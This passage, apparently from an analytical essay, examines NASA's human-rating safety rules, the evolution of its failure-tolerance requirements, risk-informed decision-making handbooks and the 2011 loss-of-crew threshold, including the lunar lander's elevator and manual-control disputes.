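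Isaacman presented the change as closer to the Columbia board's conclusions. He argued that the Associate Administrator could give more objective advice without also overseeing the directorates. This argument has some merit. If Kshatriya had kept control of the directorates while becoming chief engineer, he would have been checking programmes that he also ran, which is the conflict GAO criticised in Commercial Crew. Moving the directorates removes the most obvious form of that conflict.

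Some overlap probably remains. The directors of NASA's centres, where much of its engineering workforce is based, still report to Kshatriya. If the human-rating rules still divide responsibilities as Shivers described, the Associate Administrator has overall authority for certification, and the chief engineer is one of the technical authorities who advise on it. Kshatriya would then receive engineering advice from an office he heads. An engineer who disagreed with him as chief engineer would have to go to Isaacman for a fresh opinion, because Kshatriya is also the Associate Administrator.

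The safety panel was already listing technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges when the change came, according to NASA's summary of the panel's report for 2025. The safety office had an acting chief from December 2025 until August 2026, when Kshatriya announced Nathan Vassberg's permanent appointment in a memo that NASA Watch published in *Nathan Vassberg* (2026).

Isaacman also gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend ways to strengthen the technical authorities while preserving their independence. He asked him to consider adding one for operations, which would give the people who fly and control missions a formal voice. In the same message, Isaacman wrote that the technical authorities should work with "a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience". Programme managers already have strong reasons to be impatient, and NASA created the technical authorities so that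 some of the people involved in decisions would not share those reasons. Technical authorities can still be too slow, and delay has its own risks, as Griffin argued in 2006.

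## Failure-tolerance rules beside probability targets in human-rating

The technical authorities also have a say over exemptions from failure-tolerance rules, an older kind of safety rule that contains no probabilities. These rules set how many failures a spacecraft must be able to withstand without anyone being killed or permanently disabled. A spacecraft is single-failure tolerant if it can withstand any one failure in this way, and two-failure tolerant if it can withstand any two together. The invented capsule from earlier needs one working valve to brake and carries two, so its braking valves are single-failure tolerant. A third valve would make them two-failure tolerant.

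Engineers can check by hand whether a design meets a failure-tolerance rule, working from a description of the design. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless et al., 2024) explains that calculating reliability requires a mathematical model and failure rates for the parts.

### From two failures to one

In a 2011 presentation, NASA compared the wording of the failure-tolerance rule in successive documents. The earliest came from the Johnson Space Center, NASA's base for human spaceflight, and the later ones were versions of NPR 8705.2, the agency's human-rating rules.

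| Year | Document | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | JSC 28354 | "two-fault tolerant" or, if that is impractical, "no single failure shall cause loss of the crew" |
| 2003 | NPR 8705.2 | "no two failures shall result in permanent disability or loss of life" |
| 2005 | NPR 8705.2A | "no two failures result in crew or passenger fatality or permanent disability" |
| 2008 | NPR 8705.2B | "minimum of one failure tolerant" |
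| 2017 | NPR 8705.2C | "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events" |

The 2005 rule allowed exceptions, although its wording looks as strict as that of 2003. Designers could provide less than two-failure tolerance if it was impractical, if more redundancy would no longer reduce the risk, or if they had minimised the risk in another way. They had to start from two-failure tolerance and justify each departure. From 2008 the minimum was one-failure tolerance, and a safety analysis of each design determined whether it needed more.

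In December 2023, NASA moved the 2017 wording unchanged into a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, because the agency no longer allows technical requirements in its directives.

The 1998 document also set a probability target, a better than 99% chance of returning every crew safely over the whole life of a programme. For a programme of 100 missions, that means a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per mission, far lower than the Shuttle ever achieved. The document also required an escape system that would work 99% of the time. Studies for the Orbital Space Plane, a vehicle NASA was then planning, suggested that 99% was probably unachievable, and engineers found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would face while escaping from a failing rocket. In 2003 NASA dropped the 99% figure but kept the rule on how many failures a system must tolerate.

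### Why NASA changed the rule in 2008

Constellation, NASA's Moon-return programme at the time, interpreted the 2005 rule very strictly. Its Ares rocket had three or four parallel chains of flight electronics, depending on whether designers counted the crew's ability to abort as a layer of protection. The Orion capsule already had a weight problem, and separate systems with three or four chains apiece made it worse.

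According to the 2011 presentation, past launches suggested that tolerating one failure instead of none had markedly improved rockets' reliability, but tolerating two instead of one had made very little difference.

Under the 2008 rule, Orion's engineers started again from single-failure tolerance and added redundancy where the mission or the reliability goals required it. The looser rule let them put the added weight where the danger was greatest, and they made the key high-risk systems, including the flight electronics, two-failure tolerant. In critical systems that stayed single-failure tolerant, they cross-connected the chains so that the capsule would keep some capability after a second failure.

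NASA loosened its rule on human error for similar reasons. The 2003 version required a crew to survive any two mistakes. NASA's Crew Office objected that parts of this approach had been too burdensome on the space station and had done little for safety, because protecting against every kind of error made a system more complicated and created new ways for it to fail. The rule now requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one accidental action, such as pressing the wrong switch, even after something else on board has failed.

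The drawback of these changes is that an engineer who wants a second spare now has to find the weight for it, whereas the old rule made engineers defend leaving it out. Designers still have to justify the level of failure tolerance they choose, but on a vehicle as heavy as Orion, this shift could easily decide whether a second spare is included.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel raised another objection in a 2009 recommendation that Groen quotes. The panel welcomed the move away from relying mainly on redundancy, because the change would push teams to identify risks early and leave room for safer designs. But it warned that the approach was "viable only if a common understanding" of "sufficiently safe" existed, and NASA had left that judgement to each programme. The panel was especially worried about vehicles designed outside NASA, and it asked the agency to state acceptable levels of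 risk. This request led to the agency threshold of 2011.

When NASA relaxed the number of failures a system had to tolerate, it needed a probability target to replace some of the discipline the stricter rule had provided. Some engineers wanted to replace failure tolerance with a reliability requirement, while others wanted two-failure tolerance throughout. NASA kept a minimum of one-failure tolerance because it could not validate reliability-based analyses. This seems a sound reason, since confirming a calculated risk of 1 in 270 would take hundreds of flights.

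### Spares that fail together

The launch record is what one would expect if spares often fail for the same reason. Suppose a spacecraft carries two copies of a part that fails on 1 mission in 100, and that a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause that disables every copy at once, such as a design flaw or contaminated fuel. The chance of losing both copies to the shared cause is:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

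The other nine-tenths of failures are independent, so the chance of losing both copies that way is:

(0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

Together these come to 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. That is more than ten times the 1-in-10,000 risk for two independent copies.

| Identical copies | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
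| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

With a shared cause of failure, the first spare cuts the risk by a factor of nine and the second cuts it by only about 7%, but both count equally under a failure-tolerance rule.

Risk analysts call the shared fraction the beta factor. To estimate it, Hodson and colleagues recommend looking at parts installed close together, threats such as fire or leaking fluid, and anything the copies have in common, including their design and software.

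One spare of a different kind can add more safety than two identical ones. Suppose a backup works on another principle and shares no causes of failure with the main part, but is less reliable and fails on 1 mission in 50. The part and its backup would both fail on 1 mission in 5,000. This arrangement is five times safer than three identical copies, even though by a simple count it tolerates one failure and they tolerate two. NASA's standard states that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of the rule. Its example of a different kind of backup is Russia's Soyuz capsule, which can use a simpler ballistic entry if its main attitude control fails. The standard also notes that different backups do not help if they all draw power through one conduit and something cuts it.

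A spare also has to take over when it is needed. Hodson and colleagues compare two models of a spacecraft with a main computer and a backup. Predicted reliability over a year is 62% higher in the model where the backup responds to every failure than in the one where some failures go undetected. Engineers typically assume that a computer's built-in self-tests catch fewer than half of its faults. If a computer fails on 1 mission in 100 and the backup detects half of those failures, the pair fails on about 1 mission in 198. The spare then roughly halves the risk, whereas the calculation based on independent failures predicted a hundredfold reduction.

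Software is the extreme case, because every copy of a program contains the same errors. The Shuttle had four main flight computers running the same code and a fifth running separately written code, in case one error stopped the other four. In 2003 NASA made independently developed backup software a requirement for ascent and entry. By 2008 it required only some capability to mitigate dangerous software behaviour. The Ares team then judged that the rocket's flight was short enough, and its code simple enough, to do without separate backup software, but Orion's engineers chose a backup with different hardware and software, which would keep the crew alive until they could recover the main system.

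In other cases the failure count is the stricter test. A single part that fails on one mission in a million breaks the rule if its failure would be fatal, while two independent parts that each fail on one mission in ten satisfy it, even though both fail on one mission in 100. Hodson and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of requirement as complementary. Under the failure count, designers cannot claim that a part is too reliable to fail, and the reliability requirement ensures that redundancy has reduced the risk enough.

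The two methods also treat escape systems differently. In the invented capsule's risk assessment, an escape system that worked nine times in ten cut the risk of losing the crew to a rocket failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. That system does not count toward the failure-tolerance rule, because the rocket has still exploded and the escape may fail. Returning early from orbit with the normal equipment does count, because it can prevent the catastrophe. A design that relies heavily on its escape system could therefore have a good loss-of-crew estimate and still break the rule.

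Counting failures also takes judgement. Designers could make a vehicle look more failure-tolerant than it is by counting each chip inside a computer as a separate component, or by considering only computers that go silent and not those that send wrong commands. Hodson and colleagues rule out both practices unless NASA agrees to narrower assumptions. They also report a "disconcerting trend" of designers misinterpreting failure-tolerance requirements or leaving them too vague.

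### Hazards that a spare cannot control

Because a spacecraft cannot carry a second hull, the standard exempts failures of the primary structure, and structural failures of pressure-vessel walls and pressurised lines, from failure tolerance. Other catastrophic hazards can be exempt only if failure tolerance cannot control them, the technical authorities agree, and the director of the Johnson Space Center accepts the risk for the crew. NASA's examples of hazards that need a different approach include radiation, orbital debris and the "aerothermal shell shape", which in practice means surfaces such as the heat shield.

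Engineers rely on margin for exempt parts, designing them to withstand more than they should ever meet, controlling their manufacture, and inspecting them more closely. Typical margins in the deep-space rules in Bayt are a safety factor of 1.4 and four times the required life. Feynman's objection to the Shuttle's O-rings also applies, because a margin means little once a part starts to suffer damage its design did not allow for.

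Bayt's rules also allow a "reliability-informed" approach, in which engineers argue that a single part is reliable enough to fly without a spare. They have to verify this statistically, mostly with real test data, and may have to test parts until they break. Showing with 95% confidence that a part fails no more than 1 time in 1,000 would take 2,995 trials without a failure.

Redundancy is attractive partly because it reduces the testing needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10,000 directly would take nearly 30,000 trials, but two independent valves can reach it with the 299 trials that support a rate of 1 in 100 for each. This reduction depends entirely on the valves failing independently, which testing them one at a time does not check.

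Because of the exemptions, failure-tolerance rules also do little to control some of the largest risks. A second computer or valve does not protect against orbital debris, the leading risk for both the late Shuttle and Commercial Crew, though a probabilistic risk assessment includes it.

### Clause 3.2.2

In the 2008 rules, paragraph 3.2.2 was the failure-tolerance requirement. By 2011 NASA had amended NPR 8705.2B, and paragraph 3.2.2 instead required a space system to meet "probabilistic safety criteria" derived from the agency's safety goals and thresholds, with a specified degree of certainty.

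In its published rationale for the clause, NASA wrote that a calculated value is not enough to show that a system is safe, and that meeting the criteria "can only be an element of the case". Bayt's deep-space rules later included the same caveat. Under the current version, clause 4.2.2 of the 2023 standard, officials should also consider the main dangers and how the design controls them, why some phases of flight have no backup or abort option, and whether the crew's means of survival would work in the time available.

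The clause is still binding and applies alongside the failure-tolerance rule. A capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would need an exemption or a waiver if one stuck valve could kill the crew. A waiver would also be necessary for any capsule whose calculated risk exceeded the limit, even one with three of every component.

NASA's *Quantitative Reliability Requirements Used as Performance-Based Reliability Requirements for Space Systems* similarly cautions that numerical requirements do not remove the need for fault tolerance, which keeps backups properly separated and stops one failure from spreading.

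The fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground test in 1967 shows why good reliability figures for individual parts are not enough. *The Space Safety Institute* (2020), a proposal from the international space safety association IAASS, describes a cabin filled with pure oxygen, in which engineers had not chosen compatible materials or removed possible ignition sources. The hazard was already well known in other industries. NASA had focused on component reliability, but reliability tests could not account for dangerous interactions between components.

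### The elevator on SpaceX's lander

SpaceX is building a version of Starship to land astronauts on the Moon. The crew will live near the top of the 171-foot (52-metre) vehicle and ride an external elevator to the surface from about 115 feet (35 metres) up. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA's Inspector General found in March 2026 that the crew would have no other way back in if the elevator failed while they were on the surface, and NASA could not send a rescue mission.

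The single-failure rule applies directly to the elevator on SpaceX's lander. SpaceX addresses it with a robust design and redundant mechanisms, but NASA's lander programme still lists the elevator as a top risk and is working with the company on another way into the vehicle.

Whether redundant mechanisms are enough depends on how the elevator fails. A second motor would help if the first burned out, but not if the lander came to rest at an angle that jammed the car on its rails. Such a jam is plausible because slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, and NASA requires the lander to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. Another way into the lander that did not use the same rails would protect the crew against both failures.

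Analysts could estimate the elevator's chance of failure and include it in the lander's loss-of-crew figure, but they would have little relevant evidence, since no crew has ever used an elevator on the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA does not require SpaceX to include the elevator on the uncrewed demonstration landing, and that the Inspector General objected to losing this chance to test it on tilted ground. With so little data, checking whether the crew has a second way into the lander is more useful than estimating whether the elevator fails 1 time in 500 or 1 time in 5,000.

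### Manual control of the landers

NASA also requires that a crew be able to steer their spacecraft by hand. Like failure tolerance, this is a fixed design rule, and it has a similar purpose. If every computer runs the same faulty software, a pilot who can bypass the automatic guidance is a backup of a different kind. Letting the crew choose among options offered by the automatic guidance does not satisfy the rule, since the guidance may have failed. The standard makes an exception for the atmospheric part of a launch, when the safe path may be too narrow for manual steering to help.

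NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the Starship lander meets this requirement, and NASA's Office of Inspector General was still reporting the dispute in May 2026. NASA's tracking in the March report showed the risk getting worse. If NASA and SpaceX do not resolve this before the critical design review, at which NASA confirms that a design is complete, automation could become the only way to land. Later design changes would be expensive and slow, so the Inspector General thought SpaceX might ask for a waiver. Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, had not yet made its key decisions on manual control.

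There is a reasonable case for flexibility. The Saturn rockets and the Shuttle let astronauts steer during launch, but no crew had done so by 2011. Manual controls add equipment and create opportunities for human error, and an automatic system may land a tall vehicle on rough ground better than a person can. A risk assessment could weigh these disadvantages against the chance that the pilot would save the crew. But the result would depend heavily on how often the landing software fails in a way a pilot could correct, which is hard to estimate for software that has never landed on the Moon.

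NASA has waived the manual-control requirement before, for SpaceX's Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the space station. But SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before flying a crew. The lander will have no comparable record, and a single successful uncrewed landing would add only a little to the evidence. The Inspector General recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply, and NASA agreed.

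## The 2010 handbook on risk-informed decision-making

The dispute over manual control of the lunar landers involves crew safety, extra equipment, cost, schedule and how far people trust a model of untested software. The *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) sets out the agency's procedure for choices like this, in three parts and six steps. The procedure is mainly for decisions that set a programme's direction, such as choosing a design or a contractor, but managers can also use it in the reviews that commit a mission to flight.

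NASA's rules had required managers to make key decisions in a risk-informed way since December 2008. The handbook gives guidance on how to do so, which NASA expected readers to adapt. NASA wrote it in response to programmes that had gone wrong because sponsors expected more than the resources allowed, or because managers made promises without understanding how likely they were to break them.

| Part | Step | What the team does |
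|---|---|---|
| Identify alternatives | 1 | Finds out what stakeholders want and turns it into measures |
| | 2 | Lists the feasible alternatives |
| Analyse their risks | 3 | Chooses methods and links the models together |
| | 4 | Runs the analysis and writes up the results |
| Select one | 5 | Works out what each alternative can promise at the same level of risk |
| | 6 | Deliberates, selects an alternative and records the reasons |

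### Measures and alternatives

In step 1, the team asks everyone with a stake in the decision what they want from it. It turns the answers into objectives for safety, technical performance, cost and schedule, then breaks these down until it can measure each one. "Maintain astronaut health and safety" might be measured by P(LOC), and "maximise payload" in kilograms. If an objective has no natural unit, the team invents a scale or finds a proxy. Proxies can mislead. For example, if the team uses attendance at status meetings to measure support for a project, it may count opponents who attend just to keep an eye on the project.

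Nobody can measure P(LOC) directly, so Dezfuli and colleagues treat the modelling rules as part of its definition. By that standard, Commercial Crew's figures with and without credit for inspection cameras are different measures, even though both are written as "1 in N".

Some measures also have a limit that every alternative must meet, which the handbook calls an imposed constraint. A maximum P(LOC) can be an imposed constraint, but the handbook describes limits on risk to life as hard to set in advance. NASA did not adopt an agency-wide threshold until 2011.

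Under the handbook, objectives should describe what NASA wants to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. Keeping the crew alive is an objective, while carrying a spare valve is only a means to it. The handbook treats fixed engineering standards in general as means, which would include the failure-tolerance rules. It allows that a novel design might justify a waiver if its designers can show with confidence that it meets the intent of a standard in another way. This gives engineers more freedom, but that confidence may have to come from the kind of risk model that failure-tolerance rules are meant to guard against.

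Step 2 starts with a deliberately broad list of options. The handbook's appendix describes a 2004 study that listed 34 options for the ageing Hubble Space Telescope, from doing nothing to breaking up the falling telescope with an interceptor missile. With no action, the chance that debris would hurt someone on the ground was about 1 in 250, compared with a NASA standard of 1 in 10,000.

The team can drop an alternative at this stage if it clearly breaks an imposed constraint or another alternative beats it on every measure. Early estimates are rough, so the team should lean towards keeping doubtful alternatives.

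### Modelling the alternatives

Different designs can need different analyses. One rocket might protect its crew through high reliability and generous margins, with no escape system, while a lighter, less reliable rocket might depend on a good escape system. To estimate P(LOC) for the second rocket, analysts also need to know how quickly the escape system reacts and whether the crew would survive the conditions around a failing rocket. In Step 3, analysts link the models and make sure they share inputs, so that the cost model and the lift model use the same mass.

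In step 4, a computer draws a value for every uncertain input, runs all the models and records the results, then repeats this many times. The output is a distribution of plausible values for each measure, such as P(LOC). Within each run, all the models use the same set of input values, so the results preserve links between measures. For example, in runs where the project finishes late, it also tends to cost more.

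Two alternatives can have overlapping risk distributions even though one is certainly better. If two capsules are identical except that one has a better debris shield, uncertainty about the rocket affects both equally, and the capsule with the better shield is safer in every simulation run. Analysts can show this by plotting the difference in risk between the two designs.

The depth of the analysis should match the stakes, and analysts can stop once more detail would not change the choice. They may therefore model a danger only roughly if every alternative shares it, because modeling it in detail would not help them choose. As a result, a P(LOC) calculated to compare designs may be a poor estimate of how dangerous the chosen vehicle will be.

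The team then writes up the alternatives, methods and results in the Technical Basis for Deliberation. The team should also rate the credibility of the analysis before anyone discusses the results, because a weak analysis can mislead decision-makers who trust it too much. According to the handbook, a decision must draw on this information to be risk-informed, but having the information does not guarantee that it will be.

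### Performance commitments

Suppose NASA has to choose between two hypothetical capsules. Design A uses new technology. Analysts' median estimate of its P(LOC) is 1 in 400, but they see a 10% chance that the true risk is worse than 1 in 150. Design B is more conventional, with a median of 1 in 300 and a 10% chance that the risk is worse than 1 in 220. A's median risk is 25% lower than B's.

Step 5 compares what each design could promise if both promises had the same chance of being broken. The decision-maker first chooses a risk tolerance, say 10%. Each design's performance commitment is then the P(LOC) that it has a 10% chance of missing: 1 in 150 for A and 1 in 220 for B. B can now promise about a third less risk than A, despite its worse median. The handbook calls such commitments "risk-normalized". (The 10% is the chance that the capsule turns out to be more dangerous than promised.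 It is not the chance that the crew dies.)

The choice of tolerance matters a great deal. If both distributions are lognormal, a common shape for estimates of small probabilities, the commitments are:

| Chance of missing the commitment | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 300 |
| 29% | 1 in 263 | 1 in 263 |
| 10% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 220 |
| 5% | 1 in 114 | 1 in 201 |

A is the better performer for anyone willing to accept more than about a 29% chance of breaking the promise, and B is better for anyone more cautious.

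The means are almost equal, at 1 in 298 for A and 1 in 291 for B. An astronaut about to make a single flight has good reason to compare the capsules by their means, because each mean is the probability, given what analysts know, that a flight will kill or permanently disable someone on board. By that measure, A is very slightly safer.

The case for using commitments is that a programme has to meet limits, and Dezfuli and colleagues point out that an alternative with an acceptable mean can still have a substantial chance of missing one. If the limit were 1 in 200, both capsules would pass on their means, but A would have an 18% chance of exceeding it and B only 5%. A programme that chose A might discover that the capsule exceeded the limit only after building it, when changes are expensive.

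A commitment describes only one point on a distribution, so the handbook advises looking at the rest of it before choosing. A design with a mediocre commitment might have a chance of performing extremely well, or it might be acceptable at 10% but terrible in the worst 5% of cases. A's poor commitment also comes from uncertainty, which testing might reduce. If time and money allow, NASA could build prototypes of the critical parts of both capsules before deciding.

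When there are several measures, the team sets the commitments one at a time. It might start with P(LOC), set the commitment at the value that 10% of the computer runs exceed, and discard those runs. It would then use the remaining runs to set the commitment for cost. The order can affect the results when measures are linked, so the authors suggest starting with the measure that has the lowest risk tolerance, which discards the fewest runs.

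### The mission to Planet X

The handbook's worked example is an uncrewed mission to orbit an imaginary Planet X. The spacecraft carries a plutonium power source, so one of the measures is the probability of contaminating the planet. The team has to choose whether the spacecraft will enter orbit by firing an engine or by aerocapture, which means slowing down by passing through the planet's atmosphere. They also have to choose between a basic and an advanced set of instruments. With three sizes of rocket there are 12 combinations, but only one size suits each spacecraft design, which leaves four.

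| Alternative | Months to completion | Cost | Months of data | Chance of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 55 | $500 million | at least 6 | 0.1% |
| Chance of missing the commitment | 3% | 27% | 10% | 15% |
| 1. Engine, basic instruments | 54 | $576 million | 11 | 0.07% |
| 2. Engine, advanced instruments | 53 | $881 million | 9.9 | 0.08% |
| 3. Aerocapture, basic instruments | 55 | $413 million | 6.8 | 0.10% |
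| 4. Aerocapture, advanced instruments | 54 | $688 million | 4.9 | 0.11% |

The tolerance for schedule risk is low because a late spacecraft would miss its launch window. The tolerance for cost risk reflects NASA's policy of budgeting for a 70% chance of meeting both cost and schedule. Although each commitment is cautious on its own, each alternative has only a 54% chance of meeting all four (0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.85).

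At a risk tolerance of 10%, the team can commit to only 4.9 months of data from alternative 4, which is below the six-month minimum. Raising the tolerance to 12% would allow a commitment of six months. The team considers that level of risk reasonable and keeps the alternative for the moment. It later rejects alternatives 2 and 4 because their chances of exceeding the cost limit are 57% and 47%, respectively.

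That leaves alternatives 1 and 3, although the figures for alternative 1 are inconsistent. Its cost commitment of $576 million is over the limit, which should have ruled it out. But another table gives it only a 22% chance of costing more than $500 million, so a commitment with a 27% chance of being exceeded should be below $500 million. If the $576 million figure is right, only alternative 3 remains.

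In the handbook's version, the decision-maker weighs a safer mission against a cheaper one that would also test aerocapture for future use. If the test failed, NASA would lose its only near-term chance to study the planet. None of the four measures includes the value of the test. The handbook does not say which mission is chosen.

### When no alternative meets the limit

Suppose the two invented capsules have to meet a loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270. The mean estimate for each is within the limit, but each has more than a 10% chance of exceeding it, and 10% is the most the decision-maker will tolerate. Under the handbook's rules both are infeasible, and the decision-maker is not supposed to simply pick the better one.

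The decision-maker can ask for new designs or more analysis. Tests that ruled out the worst possibilities for A might bring its commitment within the limit. The decision-maker can also reconsider the tolerance, but it would have to rise to about 30% to admit A and 33% to admit B.

The other possibility is to change the limit. The team cannot do this alone, because levels of NASA's hierarchy negotiate these limits with one another. The handbook mainly discusses changing a limit after an alternative has been chosen, when a programme discovers a risk that it cannot control within its requirements. The programme then refers the problem to senior managers, who can relax the requirement or insist on it. If they insist, the programme returns to step 1 and looks for a new or modified alternative. Repeating the analysis is partly meant to stop managers from continuing with a failing design just because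 they have already spent so much on it.

An imposed constraint therefore screens out alternatives, but people can change both the limit and how confident they need to be that an alternative will meet it. If senior managers relaxed the limit to 1 in 200 and kept the 10% tolerance, B would pass and A would not.

### Deliberation and its safeguards

Dezfuli and colleagues argue that analysis should inform a decision without settling it, because the technical information always has gaps and choosing between objectives such as safety and cost depends on values. *Risk-informed decision-making processes*, an overview from the industrial safety institute ICSI, describes similar methods at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and presents them as a complement to traditional fixed rules.

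A manager who has already made up their mind can use deliberation to justify the result, because the handbook gives decision-makers wide discretion. They choose the structure of the discussions and can appoint the person who leads them. They can change the tolerances and select an alternative by any method they like, including "solitary reflection". They can also consider matters outside the analysis, such as keeping expertise within NASA or supporting a regional economy. These may be legitimate concerns, but a manager could also use them to defend a more dangerous design.

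Performance commitments provide some protection because the same tolerance applies to every alternative, so a manager who favoured capsule A could not relax the standard for A alone. To make A look better than B on this measure, the manager would have to openly accept a chance of about 30% that the capsule will be more dangerous than promised.

The handbook also says the forum should include supporters of rival alternatives, since they have a reason to find flaws in each other's ideas. The technical authorities must agree to the risk. The decision-maker then has to produce a selection report with the arguments for and against each contender, any dissenting opinions and any violations of important engineering standards. The report should also assess whether reasonable changes in the assumptions would alter the choice.

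The handbook also warns that people tend to give too much weight to the first figure they hear, look for evidence that confirms their views, and underestimate uncertainty. They are especially likely to be overconfident about very rare events, which is a serious problem for anyone estimating P(LOC).

These safeguards make a rationalised decision easier to detect, but they probably do less to prevent one. Under the handbook, teams should set tolerances before they compare alternatives, but they may adjust them as the discussion proceeds. The Planet X team considers a looser tolerance after seeing that an alternative has missed a limit. The selection report should give both the tolerances used in step 5 and the final ones, so a reviewer could see whether they had changed and which alternative benefited. But the decision-maker is responsible for that report, so the independence of the technical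 authorities matters more than the report itself.

A decision rule based only on calculated risk would give decision-makers fewer excuses. But it would ignore everything missing from the model, and the Shuttle's early risk estimates show how much a model can leave out.

### Managing the risk after the choice

After the decision-maker selects an alternative, the programme moves to continuous risk management, a cycle of identifying and analysing risks, planning responses, and tracking and controlling the results. The programme starts with the list of risks from the selection process but has to complete it, partly because the earlier analysis may have treated risks common to all the alternatives only roughly.

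Engineers also turn the commitments into formal requirements, which may differ from them. Suppose NASA selects capsule B, for which it can commit to 1 in 220 with a 10% chance of missing it, but then writes a requirement of 1 in 270. The programme would start with about a 33% chance of missing the requirement. It would need a schedule for reducing that chance by each major review, through better hardware or tests that narrow the uncertainty. Dezfuli and colleagues suggest that managers try to renegotiate a requirement that seems too ambitious.

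A programme may later find a new risk that it cannot control, or a fix that would have made a rejected alternative more attractive. Either can be a reason to reopen the decision.

### Later handbooks and the 2025 framework

In November 2011, 19 months after the 2010 handbook appeared, NASA (2011) included the same process in a broader *Risk Management Handbook*, along with a more quantitative version of continuous risk management. NASA had practised continuous risk management since the late 1990s, mostly by judging individual risks qualitatively. The new version focused on the combined effect of those risks, which is also what a loss-of-crew figure measures.

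Version 2.0 of the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2011 edition. Its decision-making process still has three parts and six steps, but "performance targets" replace performance commitments. The new edition includes a method for allowing for unknown and underappreciated risks, and accepting the risk is now explicitly part of step 6. Setting tolerances has moved from step 5 to step 6, the deliberation step, but still comes before the team narrows down the alternatives.

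NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025) describes the new edition as guidance rather than directives. The requirement to use risk-informed decision-making comes from NASA's *NPR 8000.4C*.

*Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, March 2025) covers how NASA can know that a vehicle remains acceptably safe while someone else designs and builds it. In this framework, the part of NASA acquiring the mission first sets a "risk posture", which states how much risk it will tolerate to the crew, to others whom the mission could harm, and to the mission's technical goals. The programme must then maintain an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the mission is staying within that posture.

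The handbook uses an argument because no realistic number of flights can verify a low probability of losing a crew. For the invented capsule, an assurance case might claim that P(LOC) is below 1 in 270 and support this with separate claims about the valves, the parachutes and orbital debris. Valve tests would support the claim about the valves, and a debris model would support the claim about orbital debris. If a new debris model replaced the old one, reviewers could see which part of the argument it weakened.

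NASA and the provider, which may be a company, agree on what evidence will be enough, and the safety case develops through a series of reviews. The framework also covers whether the mission is as safe as reasonably practicable. It gives providers more freedom than the traditional approach, in which they mostly show that they have met a long list of prescribed requirements. That freedom suits companies that design their own vehicles and change them quickly.

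An assurance case is harder for a reviewer to check than a fixed requirement. The people who write it usually want the vehicle to fly, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Agreeing on the evidence in advance helps counter this bias, as do the framework's independent technical reviewers.

The framework is not yet a general requirement. In a conference paper on the same approach, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2024) reported that NASA was developing a standard based on it. The March 2025 document is guidance with example requirements, which NASA could use as a template for a binding directive.

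## The agency threshold and goal of 2011

The 2010 handbook let a decision-maker set a maximum loss-of-crew probability for every design under consideration, but NASA had no agency-wide figure to use. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had noticed this gap in 2006, the year of the dispute over STS-121. In a recommendation that Groen quotes, the panel observed that the debate before the most recent Shuttle launch had centred on two of 569 known hazards that could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had assessed the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. It also found little guidance on which risks NASA should accept and in what circumstances.

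The gap mattered more after the 2008 human-rating rules left each programme to judge its own safety. In recommendation 2009-01-02a, the panel asked for stated limits, confidence intervals, and separate limits for different activities, such as cargo and crewed flights. It suggested starting from the thresholds the Constellation programme had already set for its own missions. NASA would then share the figures with companies and other countries whose vehicles might carry its astronauts.

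### The May 2011 memo

NASA responded with a memo to the Administrator in May 2011. The memo covered only missions carrying crews to the International Space Station, and its threshold of 1 in 150 later became one of Commercial Crew's certification limits.

The threshold allowed a 40% lower risk of losing the crew than the 1 in 90 that NASA reconstructed for the Shuttle's last years, so a new vehicle was supposed to be safer on its first crewed missions than the Shuttle had become after three decades. The limits that protect bystanders are far stricter. *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework* (Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood, 2022) cites a federal rule that caps the risk of death to any individual member of the public at one in a million per launch. The crew's threshold is about 6,700 times higher, although it covers a whole mission and not just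 the launch.

The panel did not fully get the confidence intervals it wanted. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the memo called for risk assessment methods like those of the Shuttle, station and Constellation programmes, and for a comparison of the mean P(LOC) with the limit. A rule based on the mean does not correspond to any fixed level of confidence. A vehicle with a mean risk of exactly 1 in 150 passes, however wide the uncertainty. If the uncertainty is lognormal and as narrow as in the 2009 Shuttle assessment, where the top of the 90% range was about twice the bottom, there is a 46% chance that the vehicle is more dangerous than the threshold. If the top of the range is instead 27 times the bottom, that chance falls to 31%, but there is also a 5% chance that the risk is worse than 1 in 48.

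The memo also set a long-term goal. Together, the two figures divide the scale of calculated risk into three zones.

| Calculated risk | NASA's view of it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Intolerable for a station crew | A termination review of the programme |
| Between the threshold and the goal | Tolerable for now | The programme must keep upgrading the vehicle |
| Below the goal | Acceptable for repeated missions over the long term | The programme no longer has to run upgrades just to reach the goal |

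NASA's own safety specialists were less definite about the consequences of exceeding the threshold than the termination review suggests. The second volume of the agency's *System Safety Handbook* (NASA, 2014) says that breaking a limit on mass, cost or schedule can stop a mission, whereas the implications of exceeding a loss-of-crew threshold are "not so clear-cut". In 2018, GAO was still recommending that NASA clarify how it would determine its tolerance for losing a crew, and NASA agreed only in part.

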